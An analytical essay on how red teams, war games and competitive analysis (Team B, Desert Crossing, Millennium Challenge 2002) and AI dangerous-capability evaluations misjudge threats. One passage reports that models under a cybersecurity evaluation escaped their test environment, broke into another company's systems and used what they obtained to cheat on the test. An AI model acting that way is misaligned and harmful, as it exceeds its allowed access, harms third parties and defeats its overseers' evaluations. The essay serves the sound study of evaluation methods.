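# How adversarial exercises overstate or understate threats, and what this means for AI capability evaluations

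## What exercises and capability evaluations measure, and what counts as an error

An adversarial exercise is an organised attempt to judge a threat by having people argue or act as the opponent. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies run such exercises because opponents hide their abilities and plans, and because people who look after a defence every day stop seeing its weak points. AI developers and governments now run related tests on AI models to learn whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Both produce judgements about a danger that nobody has seen in full. Some of these judgements have overstated the danger and others have understated it, and it takes some care to tell which error occurred.

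The term "red team" comes from American war games, which set a "blue" team against a "red" enemy, and it later spread to cybersecurity and then to AI, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recounted in 2025. A red team is the group of people who play the attacker, or the "surrogate adversary" in the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019). One such team, at the US Federal Aviation Administration, warned of critical security gaps before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

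In a war game, players on opposing sides make decisions under set rules, and each decision changes the situation the next player faces. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, for example, the red side sent its orders by runner and attacked with suicide boats. The control group, which the military also calls the white cell, sets the rules and decides outcomes.

Competitive analysis, which needs no role-playing, gives a second group of analysts the same evidence as the first to see whether they reach a different conclusion. In 1976, for example, an outside panel called Team B did this with the CIA's evidence on Soviet forces. The AI counterpart is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers might put a model inside a copy of a company's network, tell it to take over the main server, and record how far it gets.

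People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. Cancian (2017), reviewing Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, pointed out that Zenko counts simulations, break-in tests and rival analysis all as red-teaming, while the more common definition covers only looking at a problem from the adversary's side. Usage in AI is even looser. CSET found that many people treat "red-teaming" as the same thing as "capability elicitation", which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A tester who tricks a model into answering a forbidden question has learned that its safeguards are weak, but not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. News stories about "jailbroken" models often confuse the two.

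AI evaluations come in four main kinds. A question benchmark is a fixed exam, say on virology, that a program can mark. In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to carry out many steps by itself. In expert probing, a specialist spends hours or days talking with the model to see whether it will give dangerous help. A human uplift trial gives one group of people the model and another only ordinary resources such as the internet, and the uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. The question benchmark costs the least to run and is the furthest from any real act of harm.

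### Capability, intent and opportunity

A credible threat needs intent, capability and opportunity, according to *Integrating Threat Intelligence*, a guide by the security company Context Information Security for organisations that defend computer networks. Intent is what an actor wants to do, capability is what it could do with its skills and tools, and opportunity means having access to the target, the materials and enough time. The organisers of any exercise observe only one of these and supply or assume the other two.

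| Exercise or test | What the organisers observe | What they supply or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team break-in | Whether this team gets past a real defence (opportunity) | Intent, by order; attackers with about the same skill |
| War game | How players choose under pressure (a stand-in for intent) | The capabilities of both sides, which enter as rules and data |
| Competitive analysis | How well the same evidence fits another reading | Whatever the evidence leaves open, often intent |
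| Question benchmark | What the model knows (part of capability) | That knowledge is what an attacker lacks; intent; materials |
| Agent task | Whether the model completes a chain of actions (capability) | A test system that resembles real targets; someone to set the task |
| Expert probing | What a specialist can draw out of the model (capability) | A user who could draw out the same and would want to |
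| Human uplift trial | How much better people do with the model (capability) | Volunteers and tasks that resemble real attackers and real harm |

Many of the problems start in the right-hand column. A red team of brilliant burglars will get into almost any building, but that is little evidence of what ordinary burglars could do. According to Cancian, Zenko observed that the best cyber red teams work hard to use only simple techniques that a realistic adversary could use. They do this to keep an assumption about capability from determining the result.

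All four kinds of AI test observe capability and leave most of the rest to assumption. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tries to include the other parts. It defines an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when the skill "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The guide pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's money, expertise, materials and access as a ladder, part of which the actor has already built and to which a model adds rungs. A model may give the same explanation of uranium enrichment to someone with no centrifuges, who remains far below the gate, and to a state with a nuclear industry, which was already close. A score for the model alone therefore cannot measure risk, and the evaluation question has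 to specify an actor.

CSET similarly pointed out that how much a language model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Testing the model alone may partly capture the first two factors, but it leaves out the network.

When a model acts by itself, there may be no malicious user, so the question of intent becomes whether the model will pursue something its operators do not want. CSIS treats this as a separate subject, misalignment, and observes that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both.

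### Overstatement and understatement

In this report, a reported threat estimate is overstated if it was higher than the evidence available at the time supported, and understated if it was lower. Later events can suggest that an estimate was overstated or understated, but they don't prove it.

In February 2003, before the Iraq war, for example, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that an estimate of several hundred thousand soldiers for postwar Iraq was "wildly off the mark". He said it was hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war. RAND's *After Saddam*, a study of the planning for the occupation, compared this with Bosnia and Kosovo, where such operations had needed about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had 25 million people, so the same ratio gives 500,000. RAND added that terrain, violence and the attitude of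 neighbouring countries all shift the number. Still, anyone proposing a far smaller force in early 2003 should have given Congress a reason why Iraq would be easier than Kosovo, and finding a larger force hard to imagine doesn't count as one. We can therefore say that Wolfowitz understated the danger without knowing about the insurgency that followed.

A worst-case bound is the most that an opponent or a model might be able to do. A defence planner may have good reason to ask for one, and it is not an error just because it is nearly always higher than the actual capability. It becomes an overstatement when somebody passes it on as a best estimate.

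Bad luck does not by itself make a forecast wrong. If a forecaster gives an attack a one-in-ten chance, the forecast isn't a mistake whether or not the attack comes. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events given a one-in-ten chance happen about one time in ten. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and a single exercise can neither establish nor refute it.

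A correct warning can also look like a false alarm because it prevented the harm it predicted. An airport that fixes its checkpoints after a red team's report may never suffer the attack, and critics can then say that the red team exaggerated the threat. The design of AI evaluations creates the same problem. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) described the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe or cheap tasks that stand in for the harmful act), and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, this triggers a response such as holding back its release. When the response works, no harm occurs, so the outcome can't show whether the alarm was correct.

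This is one reason why ground truth, the facts that would show whether an estimate was right, is so often missing. Another is that the events are rare or have never occurred. Governments also keep their real capabilities secret for decades. And nobody can run the decisive experiment, because evaluators will not let volunteers make a pathogen and, as CSIS notes, safe tests cannot reproduce a classified network or a real crisis. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators who predict the abilities of future models had no track record as of late 2024, and may have few generations of models on which to build one before models become dangerous.

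Occasionally an incident shows directly what models can do, so evaluators don't have to infer it from a proxy. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This showed that the models could compromise a real company, but the absence of such incidents would not have shown that they were incapable of it.

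### Where error enters

An estimate of a threat can go wrong in the exercise or test itself, in the inferences people draw from it, or in how the result is reported or used.

The most familiar errors happen during the exercise or test and distort what observers see before anyone interprets it. A control group may forbid the red team's best move. The red team may have skills or inside knowledge that no real attacker has. In an AI evaluation, the testers may give the model too little time or poor tools, and record a failure where better elicitation would have produced a success.

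Evaluators can draw the wrong conclusion from a test that ran perfectly. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous, and the evaluators will understate the threat. Passing the proxy proves that a model is dangerous only if nothing else stands between passing and doing harm, and something nearly always does. For instance, writing a good laboratory protocol is evidence of skill at writing protocols, but someone must still carry out the experiment and get the cells to grow. The same proxy can therefore mislead in both directions, depending on who reads the result and what they want to conclude.

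CSET states that red-teaming generally can prove that a weakness exists, but that failing to find one does not prove there are none.

The last stage is reporting or using the findings. An organisation can make an error here in what it tells others or does next, even if the exercise was sound and the conclusions sensible. CSET describes a common version, in which a company says that it will red-team a model for safety and the public takes this to mean that the model will be safe. A summary may also omit the words "worst case". Or the right people may receive the finding and not act on it, which according to Cancian is what happened to the aviation red team's warnings before September 2001.

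### Desert Crossing, 1999

The war game Desert Crossing is a good example of this last kind of failure, because the exercise held up well. After American air strikes on Iraq in 1998, General Anthony Zinni, who led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, concluded that the United States had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. He convened a seminar of over 70 people from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and other agencies. The Hoover Institution dates the seminar to 28–30 June 1999. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother 2006), the commentary that the National Security Archive published with the exercise's documents, puts the games in late April, but the papers from that month concern a preparatory intelligence conference, so the June date is probably right for the main event.

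The CENTCOM exercise, usually called a war game, was closer to a structured discussion. CENTCOM presented a draft plan, and the participants debated its phases and risks. They properly considered the "worst case", which is a bound, separately from the "most likely" case. They concluded that removing Saddam could lead rival forces to compete for power, split the country along religious and ethnic lines and antagonise its neighbours. Restoring order and securing the borders might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as serving foreigners. Some groups of participants expected a period of widespread bloodshed between factions.

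Much of this happened after the 2003 invasion. One war in one country cannot show that the participants were well calibrated, but people who knew the region, using the evidence available in 1999, gave the dangers more weight than the planners of 2003 did.

The exercise is also easy to misread. Newspapers later described it as predicting that Iraq would take 400,000 troops, but that figure was an assumption given to the seminar, not a finding. Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, concluded in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* (2006) that America would have ended up with a failed state even with 400,000 soldiers on the ground. This is closer to what the seminar found but still too strong, because the participants had judged only that chaos might follow.

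Zinni asked the State Department and other civilian agencies to take on parts of a reconstruction plan but, by his account, they were not interested. When war approached, Zinni, by then retired, called CENTCOM and told the staff to revisit Desert Crossing. Strother quotes the reply as Zinni remembered it: "What's that? Never heard of it." By this account, CENTCOM had forgotten the findings within about three years.

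Other accounts suggest that officials knowingly set the exercise aside rather than forgetting it. Zinni wrote in *The Battle for Peace* (2006), from which the broadcaster VPM published an extract, that the defense secretary had called CENTCOM's existing war plan "old and stale". The Air Force general Victor Renuart said that planners considered the exercise's conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions, and CENTCOM preferred one, supported by light infantry. RAND reports that General Tommy Franks, Zinni's successor, rewrote the war plan because, he argued, the old one took no account of newer precision weapons or of the fighting in Afghanistan. But newer weapons had no bearing on whether Iraqi factions would fight each other after Iraq's army was defeated, which was the seminar's subject.

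Under either account, the failure came after the exercise, but the remedy would differ. An organisation that forgets findings needs an archive and someone assigned to consult it, while one that rejects a finding needs to record why, so that others can check whether the reason is relevant to the finding.

A warning that fails to change a plan does not always belong under this heading. In early 2003 the headquarters for the ground invasion of Iraq war-gamed its own plan, with a red team under Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson. By mid-February some of its planners had concluded that a fast victory would leave troops in the wrong places when the regime collapsed, and they told their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan. According to RAND, McKiernan kept the combat plan because the Iraqi army was still the greatest immediate threat and there were too few soldiers to deal with both problems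 at once, but he ordered a follow-on plan for the aftermath. He may have made the wrong choice, but he knowingly accepted one risk over another, which is different from never having heard of the problem.

### How much a result can tell

How much a result should change our estimate of a threat depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the threat is real than if it is not. If a red team of average skill walks through a checkpoint unnoticed, that is strong evidence that the checkpoint is weak, because this would happen often at a weak checkpoint and hardly ever at a strong one. If a model correctly answers textbook questions about viruses, that is little evidence that it could help someone build a weapon, because a harmless model trained on the textbook would also answer them correctly. The ratio in this case is close to 1, and a result with a ratio of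 exactly 1 carries no information. Failing the same questions would be stronger evidence that the model is harmless, because a dangerous model would seldom fail them unless the testers had done a poor job of eliciting its capabilities.

Intelligence analysts have long used the same idea without the arithmetic. In the method described in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, they draw a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They then consider the "diagnosticity" of each item of evidence, meaning how well it separates one explanation from another. Agencies adopted the technique to counter confirmation bias, the habit of collecting support for what one already believes. Dhami and colleagues (2019) describe one of its steps as adjusting belief in a hypothesis according to how diagnostic the evidence is. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well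 should not change an analyst's belief in any of them, however vivid it is.

When an exercise is rigged, the ratio is 1 whichever way the organisers fixed the result, because the result would be the same whether the enemy was weak or strong. A control group might decide that the home side will win and overrule any move that threatens this. Or a sponsor might pick analysts because they already think the enemy is stronger than the official estimate allows, and who would report a grave threat whatever the files contained. Zenko's warning, in Cancian's summary, that red teams do no good as cover for a decision already made is much the same point.

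An exercise can be rigged without anyone intending it. When the planners of the 2003 invasion calculated how many brigades they would need to keep order in Iraq, they limited the answer to the units available in the theatre and assumed a working local police force. RAND found that nobody ran the calculation without that limit. Planners cannot find a shortage this way, however large it is. AI evaluators can make the same mistake with a model trained to refuse dangerous questions. If they test only that version and it refuses everything, it will score near zero whether or not it is capable of answering. This is one reason to follow CSET's suggestion of also testing a version without safeguards.

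A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the earlier estimate unchanged, so exposing a rigged exercise doesn't prove the opposite of its conclusion. People tend to forget this and infer, for example, that the enemy must be weak because the panel that raised the alarm was stacked. The ratio also applies to a particular observation, so a fixed verdict doesn't make everything else in the exercise worthless. A move that the red side tried before the control group overruled it may be highly informative. A panel whose conclusion anyone could have predicted may still have found a real mistake in the official estimate, which a reader can check without trusting the panel.

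## Worst-case analysis by a selected panel: Team B, 1976

The organisers of Team B, the outside panel that competed with the CIA in 1976, picked its members for their known views. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel accused the American intelligence agencies of underestimating the Soviet Union for more than a decade. It was right about an important part of that record, but its own forecasts overstated the threat on nearly every point that anyone could later check.

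The panel's target was the National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative document the agencies produce together. One yearly estimate, numbered 11-3/8, covered Soviet nuclear forces and defences, and every side used it in arguments over defence budgets and arms control.

### How the board obtained its exercise

Pressure on these estimates had been building since the mid-1960s, when Soviet missile numbers began to rise faster than forecast, according to *Breaking the ONE*, Pulcini's history of how the agencies produced them. The drafters preferred a text that all agencies agreed on, with dissent in the footnotes, but many officials wanted to see the disagreements. In 1966 Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the State Department, suggested that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff dismissed the idea as "another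 Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength.

Some of the pressure on analysts was plainly for a particular answer. In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted Congress to pay for a missile defence system, and its case would have been stronger if the Soviet SS-9 missile had carried several warheads, each with its own target. The analysts found that it did not. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, softened some of the wording after the White House and the Pentagon complained, but the finding stayed. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective on four decades of estimates, that every agency accepted it within about a year.

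The critics got their rival analysis through the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, prominent outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work for the president. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of central intelligence, replied, with the support of all the agency chiefs, that the board should first look at the estimate already in progress. Three board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, examined the agencies' work. The board found the 1975 estimate weak and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976.

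By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford faced a challenge from the right wing of the Republican party, which opposed détente, his policy of easing tension with Moscow through arms talks and trade. Pulcini describes the exercise as a concession to that wing, as does Cahn, a former arms-control official, in the 1993 article *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*. Bush agreed to the exercise, and he and the board had settled the ground rules by June.

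### A panel and a question that pointed the same way

The board wanted competition on a few disputed questions rather than the whole estimate, so the organisers set up three B teams. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and one Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the last of these. The objectives team had to judge intent, which satellites could not photograph, while the two technical teams studied physical quantities that better measurements could eventually settle.

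Accounts differ slightly on who chose the members. Pulcini writes that Bush asked the board to appoint them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reports that Bush's representatives made the arrangements and board members took an active part in the selection. In both accounts, people who had already concluded that the estimates were too low helped choose the reviewers.

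Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had pressed the administration to address the estimates' shortcomings while he ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official and critic of the arms talks. Paul Wolfowitz, whose 2003 testimony on Iraq would prove too optimistic, was an adviser.

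The panel disclosed this in its introduction, which states that the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. A sympathetic modern reprint, the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, replaces that sentence with an ellipsis, followed directly by the panel's assurance that it tried to look at the evidence objectively. Readers of the reprint therefore don't learn how the members were chosen, which they need to know to judge that assurance.

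The panel's instructions were a separate source of bias. The panel was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates allowed. Nobody asked a second team whether a good case could be made that they were less so. Able advocates can nearly always make a good case from plentiful, ambiguous evidence, and they could have made this one whether Soviet leaders were planning to win a nuclear war or were afraid of losing one. A "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it provided little evidence about which was true.

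These instructions would have led even a balanced panel to argue one side, and Pipes's panel would have started from a pessimistic view even if the question had been neutral. Because the instructions and the choice of members both introduced bias, nobody can say how much each contributed. The panel also had only twelve weeks and acknowledged that its report suffered from haste.

### The panel's argument

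Team B built its case roughly as follows:

1. The estimates relied on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices, which show what weapons a country has but not why it built them.
2. Nobody can interpret weapons without some idea of their owner's purpose. Analysts who don't state such an idea will assume one unconsciously, and will usually assume that the opponent thinks as they do. The panel called this "mirror-imaging".
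3. American analysts had therefore assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack, and would rather spend the money on civilians.
4. Soviet history, military writings and speeches to domestic audiences pointed the other way. They treated nuclear weapons as one instrument of policy among many and held that a country could fight a nuclear war and win.
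5. Soviet leaders had been cautious because they were weaker than the United States, so they would take more risks as they grew stronger.
6. Missiles, bombers, civil defence shelters, hardened command posts and research on hunting submarines all made sense together as preparation for such a war. The estimates had missed this by judging each programme alone.

The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted as much superiority as they could get. It thought they might expect to have enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests by force. It also saw an earlier danger that might peak between 1980 and 1983.

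The first two premises are sound, and a reader can accept them without accepting the rest. The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, and the panel protected both from contrary evidence. It treated what Soviet leaders told their own people as a true guide to their aims. It assumed that milder private statements to Westerners were attempts to influence foreign opinion, so no reassuring statement could count against either premise. It also interpreted bold Soviet moves as aggression and cautious ones as a sign only that the time to act had not come.

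Some of the textual evidence was also weaker than it looked. The panel cited an eighteenth-century treatise by the Russian commander Suvorov as proof of an offensive spirit, and translated its title as the "science of conquest". Cahn points out that the Russian title means the science of winning, which every army studies.

The panel also left American forces almost entirely out of its analysis and declined to assess whether the Soviet Union could achieve its aims. This was a reasonable limit for a short study, but it restricted what the panel could conclude, since a government may want superiority with no prospect of getting it. Garthoff counts 9,200 American strategic warheads in 1980 against 6,000 Soviet ones. The panel still judged that Soviet leaders probably believed their ultimate goals were closer than ever.

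### Backfire bombers

The Backfire was a new Soviet medium bomber. The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet air force meant it for attacks on the United States or for targets in Europe and China. In late 1976 there were a little over twenty at two bases. Team B forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", which would have required nearly 70 new aircraft a year. According to Garthoff and Cahn, the Soviet Union had 235 in 1984, which works out to about 30 new aircraft a year.

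The forecast may still have been reasonable in 1976, because production seven years ahead is hard to predict, and the panel wrote "perhaps". But the panel gave no lower figure and added only that a factory's expansion might mean even higher output. Readers could not tell whether 500 was the panel's best guess or closer to a worst-case bound.

The dispute over the bomber's purpose is more revealing. The panel fairly listed the evidence for the CIA's view that the Backfire was intended for Europe and China: the Soviet air force had no large tanker fleet, had practised little aerial refuelling, flew the bomber on relatively short missions and did not station it at forward bases. Against this, every Backfire the agencies had observed carried a refuelling probe. The panel also argued that the Americans themselves classed their FB-111 as a strategic bomber, although its unrefuelled range was shorter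 than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

The probe was good evidence of capability. But when the panel compared the Backfire with the FB-111, it used American practice to infer what Soviet planners might intend, which is the mirror-imaging it condemned in others. Garthoff reports that the Soviet air force trained with the Backfire and deployed it for use in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had argued. He thinks American analysts, preoccupied with attacks across the ocean, repeatedly failed to see how much Soviet leaders worried about enemies near their own borders.

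### Submarines and the missing evidence

American missile submarines were hard to destroy because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate concluded that the navy had "little potential" for finding them within the next ten years. Team B objected that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, such as by their wake or magnetism. If it was, the spending should have produced a working system, but nobody had seen one.

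The panel wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some such systems and would deploy more in the next few years, but did not consider the simplest explanation, that the research had failed.

This gets the direction of the evidence wrong. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a working system exists, and thinks the Soviet navy would have a 75 per cent chance of hiding it. Seeing nothing is certain if there is no system and 75 per cent likely if there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 and the estimate should fall to about 16 per cent. If concealment were perfect, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Heavy spending was a reason to start with a higher estimate, but failing to see a system could not raise that estimate, however good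 the concealment.

Part of the panel's complaint was fair. The agencies admitted they knew little about the direction of Soviet research, which made a firm ten-year forecast hard to defend. The panel asked for a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the answer, and if it had stopped there, it would have made a useful point about calibration. But the forecast turned out to be right. According to Cahn, a later study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no prospect of anyone developing such technology in the foreseeable future.

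Suspecting concealment is sometimes reasonable. The panel also worried about the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile that shared two of its stages with the intercontinental SS-16 and, it believed, used the same launching equipment. A covered launcher could hold either missile, and Soviet crews could convert an SS-20 into an SS-16 by adding a third stage. The panel expected the Soviet Union to keep hiding how many parts it made. This argument is better than the one about submarines because it includes a specific method of concealment and signs for analysts to look for, such as stocks of third stages. It was still a false alarm. Garthoff records that the Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s.

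### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It thought outside experts were entitled to review the estimates and had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome and so made the exercise less useful. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one.

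The committee also blamed the agencies. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and in such a debate the speakers' skill may impress the audience more than what they say about the Soviet Union. The director's office had supervised the objectives panel loosely. Someone the committee could not identify leaked details to the press, which published garbled, one-sided accounts.

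The committee described real give and take between the technical teams and the agencies' analysts, while the meetings on Soviet objectives produced little movement on the broader issues. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Two groups who disagree about a missile's accuracy can look at the same test data and find where their calculations diverge, but they can't settle a dispute over what Soviet leaders wanted in this way. Good debate still did not guarantee a right answer. Garthoff lists the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, among the things that the B teams overestimated. The CIA made the same mistake after some impressive Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978, and corrected it a few years later.

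The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, so its finding about the panel concerns only procedure. It recommended more outside reviews, by more representative groups.

Gary Hart, a Democrat and one of three senators who added their own views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He answered the claim that the agencies needed more dissent by pointing out that they already had a right to dissent and often used it. He added that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

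Hart also objected to the role of worst-case analysis in the estimate. He saw real value in a catalogue of what an opponent might do. But he thought the director also owed the president a best judgement of what was likely to happen, and that a desire to justify new weapons, or to avoid paying for them, should not influence that judgement. People in AI policy now also argue over this difference between a bound on a threat and a best estimate of it.

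### The case for the panel

The other two senators defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it natural to pick people who disagreed with the official estimators, since the purpose was to find out why the estimators had been wrong. He wrote that someone investigating the exaggerated "missile gap" in 1962 would have picked people who had doubted it. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings, including the agencies whose work it criticises, will call the panel biased. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, argued that the committee could not judge the quality of two opposing estimates while refusing to ask which was true.

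Wallop's point is a good one, but the evidence in 1976 was secret, and the choice of members still affects how much weight readers should give a conclusion they cannot check. Moynihan's comparison also leaves out the difference between reviewing an old forecast and making a new one. Sceptics of the missile gap would have been a sensible choice for the first task, but not necessarily for the second.

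The panel's defenders had a strong case about the old forecasts. Garthoff, although hostile to the panel, gives figures that support their case. The last column shows how many intercontinental missile launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
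| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In all four forecasts from the 1960s, the real number was above the top of the range. Independent errors should have fallen on both sides, so these errors probably had a common cause. The defenders plausibly blamed the estimators' assumption that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 the estimators stated that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match the American total. Garthoff finds this view hard to understand, because the United States was itself building more than a thousand missiles for deterrence.

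He also finds mirror-imaging elsewhere. Around 1960 the estimators thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but it built 709. They had trouble seeing why Moscow would give such priority to targets in Europe and Asia, which they called "peripheral".

The agencies had also underestimated Soviet military spending. Team B cited a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, which was twice the American estimate for that year, and the agencies had already accepted the correction. A reader in 1976 thus had good reason to distrust the official assessments and to want people outside the agencies to examine the assumptions behind them.

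The first row of the table shows that the estimators had erred high by a factor of more than a hundred before they erred low, and the later errors may have been partly a reaction to that embarrassment. Such a record justifies wider ranges, but it justifies a higher forecast only if the cause of the low estimates is still present. By 1976 that cause had weakened. The arms agreement of 1972 had fixed the number of launchers, and the panel itself conceded that the most recent estimates took "a more realistic view of the Soviet military buildup".

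### How the forecasts turned out

Moynihan proposed settling such disputes by seeing which line of argument had best predicted and explained events. He found that the official estimates of the previous dozen years had failed this test, but the panel's own predictions did no better.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. Besides the bombers, submarines and mobile missiles, he cites military spending. The panel had argued that civilian economic needs were not holding back Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to in the foreseeable future. In 1982 CIA analysts calculated that Soviet defence spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The agencies had been reporting growth of 4 to 5 per cent, so they too had overstated the threat on this point.

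An internal CIA review completed in April 1989, on which Garthoff draws heavily, found that every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. Of 17 new or modernised weapon systems, 10 arrived later than forecast and only one arrived earlier. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecast for the number of warheads was too high. In 1975, analysts expected the Soviet air force to replace 94 per cent of its old heavy bombers by 1985, but it replaced about 15 per cent.

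The panel therefore told the agencies that they were underestimating the threat after many of their forecasts had begun to overestimate it. Moving the 1976 estimate towards the panel's view would mostly have made it less accurate.

Sources disagree about how far the agencies moved. The National Institute for Public Policy credits the panel with changing the way the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small. He says it encouraged Air Force intelligence, the most pessimistic agency, and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more guarded, but he attributes the changes in weapons forecasts to new evidence. The Senate committee likewise rejected a newspaper's claim that the panel had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

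Garthoff's verdict on the panel is a little too sweeping. By his own figures, its complaint about the 1960s was correct, and his examples of mirror-imaging support its second premise. He also concedes that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war, although he has seen no evidence that they ever thought they could. A later discovery counts against the panel's claim that insecurity played a far smaller part in Russian thinking than Americans supposed. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide watch for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack, and kept it up for much of the decade.

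### No cost for error

Many of the people involved believed that overstating a threat was the safe mistake. Garthoff writes that intelligence officers reasoned that an underestimate might bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to buying too much insurance. An analyst who believes this has no reason to worry about estimating too high.

The panel was even less exposed to correction than the agencies. The agencies issued a new estimate every year, so critics could check their old forecasts, and the panel filled an annex with the agencies' mistakes since 1962. The panel reported only once and attached no probabilities to its main claims. Almost no event could contradict its statement that the Soviet Union "may well expect" superiority within ten years, and no one had arranged to compare its forecasts with the results in 1986.

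In 1993, the General Accounting Office concluded that military officials had exaggerated Soviet strength in the 1980s. Cahn quotes the response of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary: "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." Weinberger added that if the United States had won the Cold War by too much, so be it.

A government that buys defence on this rule also needs to know what the extra protection costs. Cahn blamed a trillion-dollar buildup for the neglect of schools, health care and roads. Garthoff objects that the estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans partly depended on what the United States did. If an inflated estimate led the United States to build more weapons, Soviet leaders had a reason to build more in return, which could increase the danger the American weapons were meant to guard against.

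## Scripted outcomes and restricted opponents: Millennium Challenge 2002

Team B's organisers made a finding of grave danger almost certain before the panel met. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game held in the summer before the invasion of Iraq, did roughly the reverse by restricting the enemy players until the American side was bound to win. These restrictions made the enemy look weaker than the early play had suggested, but flaws in the simulation had probably made it look too strong in the opening days. People who cite the exercise tend to mention only one of these errors.

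### The two sides and the concepts

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it and required both live troops and simulation. About 13,500 people took part at nine live sites and 17 simulation sites, and technicians linked 42 computer models to simulate a war in 2007. Most accounts put the cost at $250 million. According to GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, the command planned to spend about half of a $103 million budget on the exercise, while the services paid to operate their own forces.

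The fullest independent account, Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), describes a Blue side of 350 people led by B. B. Bell, an Army lieutenant general, and a Red side of 90 led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Van Riper played a rogue commander in a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran. He aimed to keep the regime in power and reduce the American presence in the region. Blue had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate Red's weapons of mass destruction and end its regional ambitions. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, ran the control group, which could intervene to keep play fair and make sure Blue tried out every concept in the time available.

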